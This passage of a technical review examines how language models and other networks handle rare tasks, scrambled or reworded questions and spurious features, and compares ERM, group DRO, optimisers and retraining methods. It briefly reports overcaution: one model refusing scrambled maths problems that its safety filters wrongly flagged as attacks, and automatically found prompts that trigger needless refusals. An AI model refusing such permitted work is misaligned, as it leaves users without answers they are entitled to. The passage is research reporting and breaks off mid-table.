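Later models have nearly eliminated the problem with rare shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 20 models and settings on all 25 shifts, with 25 words per shift. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words, and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, decoded 98.4%. A model that could decode only the three common shifts would have scored at most 12%.

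This doesn't settle the question of improbable answers, because Chen and colleagues used only seven-letter strings that are frequent in text. Single words are also easier than whole sentences, and McCoy and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to answer without intermediate steps. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the improbable-answer test on the models of 2026, so how much of that gap remains is unknown.

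### Scrambled problems and typing errors

A related test puts hard problems into forms that almost never occur in ordinary text. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, took problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and altered the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some versions reversed the word order, some alternated letters from two problems, and others wrote the text back and forth across a grid. Where a version needed decoding, the prompt included the rule.

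On average across the 13 versions, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two smaller models with public parameters, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack.

Even the strong models did worse on some inputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran horizontally across the grid and 65% when it ran vertically. Some of the losses may come from the extra work of decoding, because the researchers limited each response to about 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished responses as wrong. This penalises a model that uses many tokens to recover the question.

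*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points in its thinking mode, more than in its standard mode. Accuracy fell most on the school word problems of GSM8K. The samples were small, at 100 questions. The same model did much better on scrambled AIME problems, although they look far stranger. Part of the reason may be that every scrambled problem could be recovered exactly, whereas a typing error can destroy information that the answer depends on.

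### Changed numbers and added sentences

GSM8K is also the basis of the best-known argument that small changes to a question break a model's reasoning. GSM-Symbolic uses 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions, with different names and numbers. The paper reports lower accuracy on the variants across 25 models and concludes that the models were not really reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of those models, using a statistical test that allows for some questions being harder than others. Accuracy changed significantly in only eight. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, a difference the GSM-Symbolic paper had described as not significant. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models.

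The remaining failures had several likely causes. One model, phi-2, stopped doing worse on the variants when it could write code to do the arithmetic. For two others, the researchers found no better explanation than reliance on patterns learned in training. The 12 models without a significant effect may still have lost some accuracy, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop. All 20 models were older and had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the result corrects the earlier claim but is weak evidence about current systems.

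Adding an irrelevant sentence to a question used to reduce accuracy more. In an example from the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the model has to work out Jessica's age. The altered version adds a sentence about the age of Claire's father. Models in a 2023 study could solve the original question but not the altered one, and in GSM-Symbolic a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

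*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested newer models on the same 100 questions. Irrelevant material caused performance to collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the models compared. The reasoning models o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash also performed well under most changes of format and wording. So on school mathematics, irrelevant material and rewording are mainly problems for older or smaller models.

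### Paraphrases and the worst wording

The effect of rewording factual questions depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing lowered the average accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o by less than three points on two sets of questions. On another set, GPT-4o's average accuracy stayed the same, but nearly one answer in ten switched between right and wrong. The model answered 79.2% of the original questions correctly. After paraphrasing, it got 6.1% of those wrong and 23.3% of the others right, and each change affected about 4.8% of all questions.

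*Hallucination-R1* (2026) looks for the worst case, using a model trained to write paraphrases that cause errors. A failure counts only if a judge finds that the paraphrase means the same as the original question. Of the questions GPT-5 had first answered correctly, it got about 5% to 10% wrong on a single paraphrase and 12% to 26% wrong in the worst case, depending on the dataset and the paraphrasing model.

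This worst-case figure is close to the perturbation risk defined at the start, but chance can inflate it. If a model randomly failed 5% of the time on any wording, it would fail at least once in five attempts on about 23% of questions. Repeating the original wording the same number of times would show how much of the worst-case figure is due to the paraphrases.

The same caution applies to the largest figure in this literature. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that, across eight models and three benchmarks, accuracy under different valid phrasings spans 74.7 points on average. A span is the distance between the highest and lowest scores, and trying more phrasings can widen it but not narrow it, so this figure is compatible with an average drop of two or three points. Rephrasing did turn correct answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse, but random variation would also tend to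 produce this result in a model that starts with most answers right.

### Riddles without the trick

A more revealing kind of small edit changes the right answer but leaves the question looking familiar. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed to explain it.

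Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. All nine did significantly worse on the altered riddles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop. In about nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the model had invented a trick. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found a similar weakness in eleven models, which were nearly perfect on 25 famous logic puzzles but did worse than people on altered versions.

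The riddle experiment included 100 people, who scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The altered riddles were easier for people, so their difficulty can't explain the models' errors. Fascendini and colleagues also tested memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest. The more fully a model had memorised a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version.

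A riddle's form is a spurious feature here. In ordinary text, a question phrased as a riddle nearly always has a trick answer, and Fascendini and colleagues accept that relying on the form might be statistically reasonable. The content still determines the answer, so a model that made full use of the content would not need the form. The main limitation is that the researchers kept the models' thinking modes off and asked for one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. Step-by-step reasoning helped a lot with ciphers, so the gap could be much smaller in normal use.

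### Difficulty, leaked questions and the training text

Tests of rare tasks have no human comparison, so they need other controls for difficulty. Decoding a cipher with a shift of two takes the same steps as decoding one with a shift of 13. McCoy and colleagues also checked that GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a sample of words, so it had access to the letters. Sorting provides a particularly good control. GPT-4 scored 80% on alphabetical order and 32% on reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. For numbers, where ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often, it scored 82% and 80%, so sorting backwards is not much harder in itself.

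The difficulty objection is stronger for improbable answers. Anyone who decodes a message imperfectly can guess the unclear words from context, but context helps only if the message makes sense. A person working quickly might also read "owl" as "own". The effect shows that the model combines uncertain evidence with knowledge of what people usually write, but systems trained in other ways could do the same.

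Leaked test questions may be a cause wherever the originals are public. In the cipher tests, the high-probability sentences came from a news site, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training. The researchers wrote the other two sets by altering those sentences. A leak can't explain the counting results. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. In the AIME tests, a leak could even make a model look more robust, because a model that has decoded a familiar problem can recall the answer.

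The effect of the training text is hardest to separate from the effect of averaging the loss. Rot-13 is about 60 times as common in web text as a shift of two, so it gets about 60 times the weight in the average loss. But the model also has about 60 times as many examples of it to learn from. An objective that weighted the shifts equally would remove the difference in weight but add no examples.

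One comparison suggests that scarce examples are not the whole cause. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, it scored 21% on probable inputs and 11% on improbable ones, a smaller gap than in decoding, where it scored 51% and 13%. A shortage of practice with rare words should lower accuracy in both directions, whereas the prior should help only when the output is probable text, as in decoding. This supports the claim that learning to predict text affects how models perform other tasks. It doesn't show that averaging the loss is responsible, since a model trained with extra weight on rare passages would still learn which sentences are probable. Testing that would require training two models on the same text with different objectives.

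## Comparisons that keep the objective and change the seed, data, scale or optimiser

Researchers can test the role of averaging by training models with different objectives, or by keeping the objective and changing the seed, data, scale or optimiser. If two models minimise the same average loss and one is far more robust, the objective alone does not determine robustness.

The strength of the evidence from such a comparison depends on what is changed. Changing the random seed or optimiser leaves the loss function the same. A larger model minimises the same loss over a wider range of possible solutions. New data change the average loss being minimised, because they change how much weight each kind of example gets.

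### A hundred runs on one dataset

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

The models were tested on ordinary sentence pairs and on HANS, which includes misleading pairs where the two sentences share words but the first does not entail the second. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap scores 0% on these misleading pairs, while random guessing scores 50%.

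| Test pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% | 19% |
| All pairs that reuse scattered words | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| Hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase of the premise | 3% | 24% | 13% |

The swapped sentences clearly show underspecification, because models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy behave very differently on them. In contrast, no run scored above 24% on the pairs in the last two rows, so the cause must be something that all the runs shared, which could be the data, the pretrained model, the optimiser or the objective. Even the best run was only moderately better than guessing on swapped sentences. The experiment therefore shows that the objective does not determine how badly a model fails,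 but it does not show that ERM sometimes finds a robust model.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many local minima that are equally attractive to BERT, so that small accidents decide which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this using the same 100 models. They took two trained models with parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and measured the loss of the blends between them:

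$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

If two models lie in the same valley of the loss surface, the loss stays low all the way from one to the other. It stayed low when the blend was of two of the five models that did best on scattered-word pairs, or two of the five that did worst. Blending one of the best five with one of the worst five raised the loss on ordinary MultiNLI pairs in between, so the two kinds of model sit in separate valleys.

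Neither valley contains fully robust models. Models in the larger valley did better when the hypothesis reused scattered words from the premise, but tended to be misled when it was a complete phrase of the premise. Models in the smaller valley tended to have the opposite weakness. So the random seed partly determines which shortcut a model learns.

In a parallel experiment on pairs of questions, Juneja and colleagues found that with more training, some models near the boundary between the two groups drifted towards the better one, while those deep inside either group became more settled there. They also note that ordinary accuracy differs somewhat between the two groups of MultiNLI models, so the average loss may slightly favour one group instead of being exactly equal for both.

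Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, joined the early layers of one fine-tuned BERT to the later layers of another. Joining a good model to a bad one barely reduced accuracy when the join came early, but accuracy dropped when more than about three quarters of the layers came from the first model. Joining two good models or two bad ones barely reduced accuracy at any depth. Good and bad models seem to build similar features and then use them differently in the last few layers.

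### A few counterexamples in the training data

The seed experiments do not explain why pretrained models do better on HANS than models trained from scratch. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) traced the advantage to 727 of the about 393,000 MultiNLI pairs used for fine-tuning, or under 0.2%. In these pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

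To test whether such pairs mattered, they ranked the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed them, starting with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily as they did so. Once 6.4% of the data was gone, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, like models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. That 6.4% includes far more than the 727 pairs with complete overlap, so pairs with partial overlap must have helped too.

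Pretraining made the models more robust by letting them learn more from the few fine-tuning examples where word overlap is misleading. It did not teach them to ignore overlap in general. ERM gives those examples very little weight, but apparently enough for a pretrained model to learn from them.

Those examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on high-overlap counterexamples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. The theory of gradient descent predicts this order. McCoy and colleagues stopped after three passes in the seed experiment, so some of their low-scoring runs might have improved with more training.

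A developer who picks the stopping point by ordinary accuracy would see no reason to train past the third pass. Stopping there would leave the model more fragile than further training on the same average loss would.

### Repeating what a model learns late

If the examples a model learns late are the useful ones, showing them more often should help. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on MathInstruct, a collection of about 262,000 mathematical questions with worked answers.

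They first trained a very small model, with 70 million parameters, on a third of one pass through the data. At five checkpoints they recorded its loss on every example, then divided the examples into two clusters by how the loss had changed. About 38% fell into the cluster with higher loss. They repeated these hard examples in the training set and fine-tuned four larger models, with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, on the expanded set.

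Repeating hard examples raised accuracy on a set of mathematics benchmarks for all four models, by up to 18% in relative terms. The extra training steps were not the reason, because repeating the same number of random examples gave about the same accuracy as no repetition, and repeating easy ones lowered it. Adding variants of the hard examples written by a language model helped less than repeating the originals, perhaps because only about half of the variants were hard. Using both helped most.

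The experiment did not test for shortcuts. Late-learned examples may simply be difficult problems, and practice on difficult problems could raise benchmark scores without making a model rely less on any cue. The experiment also kept the objective only partly fixed, because training on two copies of an example is the same as doubling its weight in the average. If each hard example appeared twice, hard examples would make up 55% of the training set instead of 38%. The result shows that changing the equal weights in the average was enough to improve scores on these benchmarks.

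### Larger models and more pretraining

Tu and colleagues also varied size and pretraining. The base models in their comparison have about 110 million parameters and the large ones about 340 million. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but was pretrained on ten times as much text. They tested the models on HANS after fine-tuning them on MultiNLI, and on PAWS after fine-tuning them on pairs of questions from Quora. Each PAWS example is a pair of questions that contain the same words in a different order and often differ in meaning.

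| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, no pretraining | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

On HANS, size and pretraining helped a great deal. On PAWS, the best of the four pretrained models was only two points better than a model with no pretraining, and the other three were worse than it.

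The Quora data contain 247 counterexamples, so a complete lack of them probably doesn't explain the difference. Tu and colleagues argue that PAWS pairs need more examples because they are longer and grammatically more complex. When they trained models directly on each test's own kind of data, using about 12,000 examples, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. Pretraining thus reduces the number of counterexamples a model needs, but for some patterns it still needs far more than the training data contain.

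Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, offers a theory of how pretraining can weaken a shortcut. It concerns BERT's form of pretraining, in which the model fills in hidden words from their context. Let $X_1$ be a word that is spuriously linked to the label $Y$, and let $X_2$ be the rest of the sentence, which determines the label. To predict the hidden word, the model has to compute

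$$\Pi = P(X_1 \mid X_2).$$

Because the word is correlated with the label, anything in the context that reveals the label also helps to predict the word. Chiang proves that, if the prediction is perfect, $\Pi$ carries at least as much information about the label as the word. He also shows that a simple classifier can learn from $\Pi$ about as fast as from the word. The word is therefore no longer the easiest feature to learn, and $\Pi$ depends only on the context.

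A toy experiment supports this. In one version, the spurious feature alone predicted the label 96% of the time and the core feature had 500 possible values. A two-layer linear network needed an average of 1,953 steps to learn the task perfectly without pretraining and 857 steps with it. When the spurious feature was useless, pretraining made almost no difference (407 steps against 392). The theory assumes that the context determines the label and that the pretrained model has learned the word's distribution exactly. Neither assumption holds fully in practice, and the proof covers only single-word cues.

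Evidence from larger models is mixed. Shuieh and colleagues ran their planted-cue experiments on Llama models of three sizes. The table shows each size's accuracy on an instruction-following task when 90% of the training data contained the planted cue.

| Training method | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.338 | 0.334 | 0.314 |
| KTO | 0.450 | 0.330 | 0.416 |
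| DPO | 0.358 | 0.372 | 0.382 |

Accuracy rose with model size only under DPO. Even then, increasing the share of patterned data from 10% to 90% lowered the largest model's accuracy by 4.2 points and the smallest model's by 1.6. These differences are small, but they provide no evidence that a model with 70 billion parameters is less affected by the pattern.

Reward models show a similar limit. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied models that score responses about images and can take a shortcut by judging the text alone. The model with 8 billion parameters was more accurate overall than those with 2 and 4 billion, but all three did badly under the hardest shifts. Training that gave less weight to examples solvable by the shortcut raised accuracy on shifted data by 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest, so the largest model gained the most from the reweighting.

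In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts that developers had taught models by accident. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and incidental features of a set can come to trigger its behaviour. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. The researchers traced many such failures in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to specific patterns in the fine-tuning examples. The unintended links persisted through later training stages, including reinforcement learning.

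Their search for misplaced behaviours in commercial models is more directly relevant to size, but the results are mixed. An automated procedure generated prompts likely to cause a given failure and kept the most successful ones. For needless refusals, every prompt it kept worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 1% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the largest of the three. For needless use of computer code, Opus had the highest rate, at 32%, compared with 28% for Haiku and 15% for Sonnet. These figures measure how easily the procedure found failures, not how often users encounter them, and the three models may differ in training as well as size.

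These results would make sense if size and pretraining mainly help a model use the evidence in its data. A stronger model learns more from usable counterexamples, such as those MultiNLI contains for word overlap. If the data never show that a cue is irrelevant, nothing in training pushes even a stronger model to drop it. Extra capacity can also go into memorising the exceptions, as in Sagawa and colleagues' image experiments, where wider networks did worse on the minority group.

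### An optimiser that learns features together

Changing the optimiser is the cleanest way to test whether it matters how a model reaches a low loss, because the data, model and objective can stay the same. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, with Muon, a newer and faster optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4.

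A weight matrix in a network receives an update that one can split into separate directions, each with its own strength. In the usual notation the update is $G = USV^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the strengths. Gradient descent moves furthest in the strongest directions. Muon sets all the non-zero strengths to 1, so that the step becomes

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,UV^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A weak feature then gets as large an update as a strong one.

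For simple linear networks, the learning times can be calculated exactly. Gradient descent learns features one at a time, and a feature of strength $s$ takes time proportional to $1/s$. A simplified version of Muon learns all features at the same rate, and finishes each in time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, because a stronger feature has further to grow. The table gives learning times for the core feature and then the spurious one when one is four times as strong as the other, in arbitrary units that differ between the two methods.

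| Stronger feature | Gradient descent | Simplified Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.25, then 1 | 2, then 1 |
| Spurious | 1, then 0.25 | 1, then 2 |

Gradient descent learns the stronger feature first. This is harmful when the spurious feature is stronger, as in the theory of gradient starvation, but it protects the model when the core feature is stronger. Muon doesn't favour the stronger feature in this way, so it avoids the harm but also loses the protection.

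In one experiment with handwritten digits, every training image contained a pixel whose position revealed the digit, so a network could reach zero loss using either the digit's shape or the pixel. The researchers varied the pixel's brightness and tested small image networks on digits without it. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, but a lower one when it was bright. Earlier papers had argued that SGD's preference for simple features makes it worse than Muon when spurious features are present, but this result shows that the claim does not hold in general.

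The comparison uses each network's best accuracy at any point in training. A developer could find that point only with test images that lacked the pixel, so the practical difference may be smaller. The main conclusion about the objective still holds, because both features predicted the label perfectly and both optimisers minimised the same loss. With the same images, the final SGD network relied more on the shape and the final Muon network relied more on the pixel.

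A small transformer also behaved differently when trained with SGD and with Muon. It was trained to continue sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. On steps of −2, which were absent from training, the SGD version did nearly as well as on steps of 2, while the Muon version did poorly. Dragutinović and colleagues found that the SGD version had learned a more compact solution shared across the steps, and that the Muon version had learned the steps more separately. The task contains no spurious feature, but the result shows that learning everything at once can prevent a language-model architecture from learning a general rule.

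Gangavarapu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified transformer, sharpness-aware minimisation learns features more evenly than gradient descent. This method takes a lot of compute because it calculates each gradient at parameters shifted slightly to raise the loss. They credit the evenness for better generalisation and present repeating hard examples as a way to get it with less compute. But repetition also helped models trained with Muon, which should already learn features fairly evenly, and their explanation doesn't easily account for this. Some of the benefit probably comes from the extra training on hard problems.

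### How well ERM does against its rivals

If averaging were the main obstacle to robustness, methods designed to replace or correct it should do clearly better. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested this with DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets. Each dataset contains images from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on all but one domain and is tested on the one left out.

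"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared ERM with eight specialised methods, giving each the same network architectures, image augmentation and number of hyperparameter trials. The full study trained 45,900 networks. It repeated the comparison with three ways of choosing hyperparameters, because that choice can determine which method performs best.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | Best specialised method |
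|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point. Their version of ERM also beat the best published results on several of the datasets, which they attribute partly to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. Much of the advantage reported in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparing new methods with a weak form of ERM.

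Nagarajan and colleagues accept the finding but reply that it "doesn't vindicate ERM of its failures" and may only mean that nobody has yet found a substantial improvement. Their point is right, since a model can perform as well as every alternative and still be fragile. But the benchmark is evidence against the stronger claim that replacing the plain average loss is enough to make a model robust.

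In six of the seven datasets, the domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. Only the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues contain a cue whose relation to the label is designed to reverse. On those digits, ERM and IRM both scored about 52% with settings chosen on the training domains, but IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% with settings chosen on the test domain. So IRM could find a more robust solution, but testing on the training domains did not identify the settings needed.

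*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that, on the coloured digits with the colour cue reversed, ERM reaches 21.1% accuracy, 13 other methods reach between 20.3% and 27.6%, and the method it proposes reaches 59.9%. As DomainBed made clear, such a gain is useful in practice only if a developer can choose the settings without seeing the reversed data.

A different defence of ERM is that networks trained with it learn the core features but combine them badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks by ordinary ERM, discarded the last layer, and fitted a new one on a small dataset in which every group was equally common. They left the other layers unchanged.

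| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained | Average, ERM | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |

The gain on MultiNLI is the most relevant to language models, and it came with a drop of less than one point in average accuracy. The gain on CivilComments is harder to judge, because model selection alone brought ordinary ERM to almost the same level in Bayat and colleagues' experiments. Retraining needs group labels, though only for a small dataset.

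Before retraining, the network could already recognise birds, but its predictions relied too much on the background. When the background matched the bird in every training image, accuracy in the worst group was 38.4%. The same network scored 94% after the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

Experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues limit how far gradient starvation can explain such failures. The group repeated Shah and colleagues' digit-above-a-picture experiments with networks that had no pretraining. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. Recovery was poor only when the match was perfect and the core feature was a photograph, which is much harder to learn than the digit. Starvation may therefore prevent a network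 from learning a core feature in extreme cases. With even a few counterexamples, the network usually learns the feature but gives it too little influence.

The problem's location is consistent with the 100 BERT runs, which differed mostly in their later layers. The remedy is still average-case training, since the new layer is trained to minimise average log loss with a penalty on large weights. The difference is that the examples are balanced so that each minority group counts as heavily as the majority.

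## Experiments that train for the worst group instead of the average

Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy in the worst group, but the researchers had to set the balance beforehand. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the balance during training, giving the most weight to the groups with the highest loss. It can use the same model and data as ERM and replaces only the average loss, so it is one of the most direct tests of whether averaging causes these failures. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because group DRO also uses a group label for each example.

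### The objective and the algorithm

Suppose the training data fall into $m$ groups, and let $\hat R_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on the training examples in group $g$. Group DRO picks

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}}\ \hat R_g(\theta).$$

In the earlier example with an 80% reliable core feature and a 90% reliable spurious one, group DRO and ERM select different models if the examples are grouped by whether the spurious feature is right or wrong. ERM selects the model with the lowest average log loss, which has a loss of 0.10 on the group where the spurious feature is right and 1.66 on the group where it is wrong. A model that uses only the core feature has a loss of 0.50 on both groups, so group DRO selects it.

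To train such a model, Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight $q_g$ for every group, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step, the algorithm picks a group and draws an example from it. It then raises that group's weight according to the loss on the example, rescales all the weights, and takes a gradient step in proportion to the group's new weight:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta;x,y)}, \qquad q \leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{h} q_{h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla\ell(\theta; x,y).$$

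The two step sizes are $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.10 and 1.66. With $\eta_q=0.5$, one update for each group raises the second group's weight from 50% to 69%. As the model improves on the second group, the group's loss falls and its weight stops growing. The extra bookkeeping added less than 5% to training time.

### Why it does nothing at zero training loss

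If a network fits every training example almost perfectly, the average loss and the largest group loss are both close to zero, so the network is nearly optimal for both objectives. The gradients are also close to zero, so multiplying them by different weights changes little.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this with BERT on MultiNLI and with ResNet50 on the image tasks CelebA and Waterbirds. They divided MultiNLI into six groups, based on the three labels and the presence or absence of a negation word. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for ERM and then group DRO.

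| How training ended | MultiNLI | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At convergence, with default settings | 65.7% → 66.4% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 60.0% → 76.9% |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | no improvement over the default | 37.8% → 86.7% | 21.3% → 84.6% |
| After a few passes through the data | 66.0% → 77.7% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 6.7% → 86.0% |

With early stopping, the model could no longer fit every training pair in MultiNLI, so the choice of objective mattered. ERM's training accuracy was 91.5% overall and 78.6% in the worst group, while group DRO's was 86.1% and 83.3%. Group DRO was less accurate on common pairs but more accurate on rare ones. On test pairs, its worst-group accuracy was 11.7 points higher than ERM's and its average accuracy was 1.4 points lower. This is good evidence that the objective affects robustness when a model cannot fit all its training data.

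Regularisation alone made ERM worse on the image tasks, because a model that can't fit all its training data loses accuracy on the rare groups. Comparing both methods at the same strong regularisation therefore exaggerates group DRO's advantage. When the researchers tuned each method separately, group DRO beat ERM by 11 points on MultiNLI, 41 on CelebA and 28 on Waterbirds, which roughly matches the gain of 10 to 40 points they report.

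Waterbirds is a partial exception to the zero-loss argument. Both methods fitted all of its training images, yet group DRO was 17 points better on the worst group. Models with the same final loss can still differ, and the changing group weights may have led the network to a different solution.

Fixed weights also lose their influence when a network fits all its data. Sagawa and colleagues cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting examples had little effect on neural networks trained without regularisation. They also cite an analysis by Wen and colleagues that predicts this for models with zero loss. The maximum-margin theory explains the result for linear models, where the weights don't affect the direction that gradient descent eventually reaches.

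Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, describe a case in which weights make no difference even without overfitting. Two distributions differ only in how common each input is, and the right answer to each input is the same in both. If the training data cover every possible input, a flexible enough model has the same optimum under either distribution. Real training sets leave out many inputs, and they show that a model can then pick up spurious features or miss core ones.

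### Fixed weights and changing weights

If giving rare groups more weight is enough, it may be unnecessary to minimise the largest group loss, as group DRO does. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with a simpler method that samples every group equally often, which amounts to minimising a weighted average of the losses. The table shows each tuned method's worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

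| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |

Equal sampling produced more than 85% of the gain on the image tasks, but it did worse than ERM on MultiNLI. The smallest MultiNLI group has 1,521 pairs, and equal sampling uses each of them about 23 times as often as ordinary training does. Sagawa and colleagues think this overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoids the problem by reducing a group's relative weight once the model does well on it. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with RoBERTa, whose worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 70.8% under ERM, 67.0% under equal sampling and 77.9% under group DRO.

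In theory, minimising a suitably weighted average loss often gives the same model as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove this for convex losses, given some conditions on the set of models. In the two-feature example, equal weights on the two groups are enough.

For non-convex losses, they give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter. A compromise setting has a loss of 0.6 on the worse point, but minimising any weighted average gives a setting that does well on one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other. This limits Arjovsky and colleagues' earlier result linking worst-case training to a weighted average. In a neural network, the worst-case solution may be a point where some weighted average has zero gradient but is not at its minimum.

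The right weights also depend on the solution, so a developer can't easily calculate them in advance. But Kirichenko and colleagues reached 74.7% accuracy on the worst MultiNLI group by retraining only the last layer with a balanced average over groups. Their setup was different, so the three-point gap to group DRO only roughly measures the value of using the maximum. Still, the result suggests that a well-chosen average can achieve much of the gain on language too.

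### Choosing the groups

Group DRO protects a model only against shifts in the proportions of the groups it is given. Zhou and colleagues show how it can fail when a group mixes examples that follow a spurious correlation with examples that break it. Suppose a feature and a label each take the value 0 or 1, and the two feature values are equally common in both groups.

| | Examples with feature 0 | Examples with feature 1 |
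|---|---|---|
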